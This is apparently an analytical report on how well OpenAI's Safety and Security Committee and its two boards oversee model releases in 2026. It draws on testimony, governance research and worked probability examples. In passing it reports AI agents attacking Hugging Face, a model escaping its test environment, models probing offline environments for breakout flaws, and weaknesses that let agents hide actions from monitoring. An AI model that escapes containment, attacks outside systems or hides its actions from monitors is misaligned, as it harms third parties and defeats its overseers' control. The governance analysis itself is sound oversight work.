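### What has the SSC done with its powers?

The best evidence is still Zico Kolter's testimony in May 2026 about the two formal requests and the many other delays that requests for data had caused. He testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit about other matters, and his testimony revealed that the committee had used its powers. Six months earlier, he had told the Associated Press that OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers the committee already had, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or restricted a release, because its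 proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most*).

Kolter told the Associated Press that the SSC could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The agreement with California goes further, letting the committee require safeguards and halt a release. The difference would matter only if managers refused a request, and Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back.

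The testimony also came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September 2026 TechCrunch reported that the committee had the final say over releases such as GPT-6 Astra, that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered a question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety. If the committee had the final say, it presumably let Astra go ahead that month, soon after OpenAI had rated the model critical for cyber capabilities. Its reasons, which don't appear to be public, would be better evidence of the quality of its scrutiny than the number of delays is.

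### Two boards with mostly the same people

In early September 2026, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had ten members, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit controls. Not For Private Gain describes this overlap as an obstacle to control, because the nonprofit's directors would mostly be checking decisions they had helped make at the PBC.

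OpenAI had until late October 2026 to add a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and Paul Christiano's appointment in September seems to have met this deadline. If nobody has left, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

The overlap would matter most in a serious dispute. Suppose the SSC refused to approve a release and the PBC went ahead anyway. The nonprofit could sue to enforce its contract or remove the PBC's directors, but nine of the 11 people deciding would themselves be PBC directors, voting on whether to sue their own company or on their own removal. The agreements with California and Delaware require directors who serve on both boards to have yearly training on their duties to each. Not For Private Gain also asks whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers, who would probably help more than training in a dispute like this.

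The same model of friendly boards offers a good argument for some overlap between boards. Adams and Ferreira consider a company with two boards, one that advises the chief executive and one that only monitors. The chief executive speaks freely to the advisers but often tells the monitors nothing. This result depends on the advisers not passing on what they hear. At OpenAI, the advisers and the monitors are mostly the same people, so what managers tell the PBC's board can easily reach the nonprofit.

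Two members of the SSC, Kolter and Christiano, sit only on the nonprofit's board and have less reason than the others to defend the company's decisions. Unless the other members have changed since 2024, they are Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who sit on both boards and receive the company's papers. This mix could be better than a committee made up entirely of either kind of director, provided that those three share what they know and Kolter and Christiano have enough influence.

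### How independent are OpenAI's directors?

Altman is the only manager on either board. But Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors in early September, including Altman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has investments in companies that work with OpenAI or supply it, such as Helion Energy.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
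- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer.
- Robin Vince runs the bank BNY, also a customer.

All six were among the nine directors on the PBC's board. A majority of that board must be independent, but the board itself decides whether a business relationship compromises a director's independence. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this requirement, but accepts that the company complies if only managers count as dependent.

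The ties aren't equally worrying. BNY is a huge bank that could manage without OpenAI and has good reasons to want safe and reliable software. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds its products on OpenAI's models, so it could benefit from an early release. Under Britain's governance code, the test would be whether each relationship was material, which is more useful than checking whether one exists.

Only one of the SSC's four earlier members, D'Angelo, is on the list. Most of the directors with the fewest known commercial ties therefore sit on the committee that reviews safety, which counts in OpenAI's favour. The list predates Christiano's appointment.

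Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointment with a possible share offering in 2027. OpenAI announced the appointments on 21 July, the day it disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The timing was probably a coincidence, since companies take months to recruit directors. The appointments added financial experience to the boards, but the SSC did not gain another AI safety specialist until September.

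OpenAI does not appear to have answered the criticism of these ties in detail, and it has not published its conflict-of-interest policy. The closest it has come to a reply about the nonprofit's role is Taylor's trial testimony. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Not For Private Gain finds this worrying because it leaves out the nonprofit's oversight. However, Taylor was answering a question about research, and the company's engineers do have to do most of the work of making a model safe.

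Outside opinion seems to have become less hopeful. In November 2025, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, especially if it could hire staff. Ten months later, he and four others signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public sign of staff to help with oversight.

### Who decided the pauses of 2026?

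OpenAI stopped or delayed important work several times between August and October 2026. These decisions are a natural place to look for the SSC's influence.

| Decision | Date in 2026 | Public explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause some training and testing | Announced 18 August | OpenAI said its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities and needed its strictest security |
| Restart the largest training run | 28 August | OpenAI announced the restart |
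| Pause training of the most advanced models | Late September | OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards |
| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| Resume training | 1 October, announced on 23 October | OpenAI said it had tightened security and blocked internet access |

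*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August pause to the model that had escaped its test environment and says that OpenAI moved resources towards safety. No public statement about these decisions appears to name the person or body that made them.

The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The article doesn't mention the board or its Safety and Security Committee. Managers may have withdrawn the model before the committee had anything to approve.

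If OpenAI's managers decided on the delay themselves, that would reflect well on them, since they listened to researchers and gave up a planned release. It would be little evidence about the SSC's scrutiny. The committee could still have influenced the decision indirectly, because managers who expect tough questions from Kolter have more reason to withdraw a doubtful model. The SSC may instead have demanded the delay and left Jain to announce it.

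The October restart is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. The public learned of the restart 22 days later. Directors may have approved it in advance, heard about it afterwards, or learned of it only when the public did.

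The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this. If the SSC knew of the findings before training resumed, a member could have asked for METR and Redwood to check the fixes first.

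Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to keep OpenAI's "model pause" in place until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Training had already resumed by the time of her report on 31 October, so they may have meant the shelved release. Their request suggests that they did not think the SSC provided enough independent oversight, even though it can already halt a release.

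### Do directors know how well they are doing?

Kolter leads the committee he describes, and people are often poor judges of the organisations they oversee. Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care*, surveyed the board chairs of about 1,000 nonprofit American hospitals, more than three-quarters of whom replied, and compared their answers with each hospital's scores on standard measures of care.

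At hospitals with low scores, 58% of board chairs thought their hospital did better or much better than the typical American hospital, and none thought it did worse. Fewer than half of all boards counted quality of care among their top two priorities, and only a minority of chairs reported that their board had received training in it.

A nonprofit hospital has no stockholders pressing for profit, so such pressure can't explain the chairs' optimism. The chairs also had facts available, because the government was already publishing hospitals' scores. They may never have looked at the scores, or may have trusted managers who told them the hospital was good.

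The survey asked only one person per board, and a chair may be more loyal to the hospital than the other directors are. The boards of high-scoring hospitals were more active on quality, but this doesn't prove that their activity improved care, since a well-run hospital may attract directors who are more interested in quality. AI developers have no agreed score that would show a director which company is below average, so it is probably even easier for their directors to overestimate their own company.

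### When do independent directors dissent?

Research on boards often has trouble separating cause from effect. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach point out in a survey of the field that a board's membership and its behaviour influence each other. For example, a company in trouble may appoint more independent directors, which would make independence look harmful in a simple comparison.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, studied votes by independent directors of listed Chinese companies from 2004 to 2012. Public records named the directors who objected to a proposal, so the researchers could compare directors who sat on the same board and voted on the same proposal. Differences between companies or proposals therefore can't explain why one of these directors objected and another didn't.

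Directors with more to gain from a good reputation were more likely to dissent. These included younger directors, who had more of their careers ahead of them. Dissenters were later rewarded with more seats on other boards, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Dissent also improved how companies were run, mainly because stockholders, lenders and regulators learned of it and reacted.

The Chinese directors in the study were all formally independent, so independence alone can't explain who spoke up. Christiano and Kolter also have professional reputations to protect, which might suffer badly if they approved a model that caused a disaster. But the Chinese directors could benefit from dissent because outsiders heard about it, whereas the public would probably never know if an SSC member voted against a release and lost.

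The findings may not fully apply elsewhere, because Chinese listed companies often have one dominant shareholder and their directors face different regulators. An AI developer also couldn't publish every objection, since some would describe a weakness that attackers could use. It could publish the number of dissenting votes each year, and the reasons for them once engineers had fixed the problem.

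### Why a record without refusals is hard to read

If outsiders learn that a safety committee has approved all of the last 20 models that managers submitted, this looks like evidence that the committee is passive, but its strength depends on what managers choose to submit.

In this invented example, an active committee would stop 1 submission in 10, and a passive one 1 in 100. If the decisions are independent, the active committee has about a 12% chance of approving 20 in a row (0.9^20), and the passive one about an 82% chance (0.99^20). A run of 20 approvals is therefore about 6.7 times as likely from a passive committee. Someone who initially thought the two types equally likely should be 87% sure, after seeing that run, that the committee is passive.

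Now suppose managers know that the active committee is strict, so they hold back their weakest cases. The committee then stops only 1 in 50 of the cases it sees, and its chance of approving 20 in a row rises to about 67% (0.98^20). A passive committee is now only 1.2 times as likely as an active one to produce the same record, so the observer should be just 55% sure that the committee is passive. GPT-6.1 Astra may be a real example of a weak case that managers held back.

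A few refusals can be just as ambiguous. Kolter mentioned two formal requests for delay but not the number of submissions. Under the first pair of invented rates, two delays in 20 submissions would favour an active committee by about 18 to 1. Two in 50 would be almost no evidence either way, and two in 200 would be the average for a passive committee. OpenAI could make Kolter's testimony much more informative by publishing the number of submissions.

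### What would be better signs?

Besides the record of refusals, there are four other measures of scrutiny. Each has a weakness, but together they would be harder to misread.

| Sign | What a company could count | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed decisions | Models that managers delayed, restricted or withdrew, and whether directors' questions played a part | Managers may credit directors with changes they had already planned |
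| Requests for evidence | Questions that required new data or tests, and how long managers took to answer | Directors can ask for things they don't need |
| Recorded dissent | Votes that were not unanimous, and written objections | Directors may settle a real disagreement before they vote |
| Time from discovery to notice | Hours between the first staff report of an incident and the first message to an independent director | The count starts late if staff don't recognise the incident |

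Requests for evidence are probably the most useful sign of scrutiny for an AI developer because they are likely to be much more common than refusals, as they were on the Israeli boards. Suppose, again using invented rates, that an active committee asks for new evidence on one submission in three and a passive one on one in 20. If a committee approved all of its last 20 submissions but asked for new evidence on six, that number of requests would be about 600 times as likely from an active committee as from a passive one.

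The figure would be less informative once directors knew that outsiders were watching it, because a passive committee could easily make six pointless requests. A company could guard against this by also recording what each request led to. If directors asked for 200 more runs of a test, for example, the company could record whether the results led managers to add a safeguard or went unread.

The time from discovery to notice is harder to fake, provided that the company measures it from the first staff report and not from a manager's confirmation. It also covers incidents that never lead to a vote. The SSC knew about the Hugging Face attack within four days of OpenAI discovering that its agents were responsible. Measured from the first signs in late May, the delay could have been eight weeks, or much less if someone told the committee earlier.

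OpenAI could publish such figures in the PBC's public report on its progress towards the mission. Its agreements with the two states require this report at least once a year, and the first was due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to include when and how the SSC had required safeguards or delays. The figures would not reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. For example, OpenAI could disclose that the committee had reviewed 30 submissions, asked for more evidence on 11, delayed two and learned of serious incidents within 20 hours on average.
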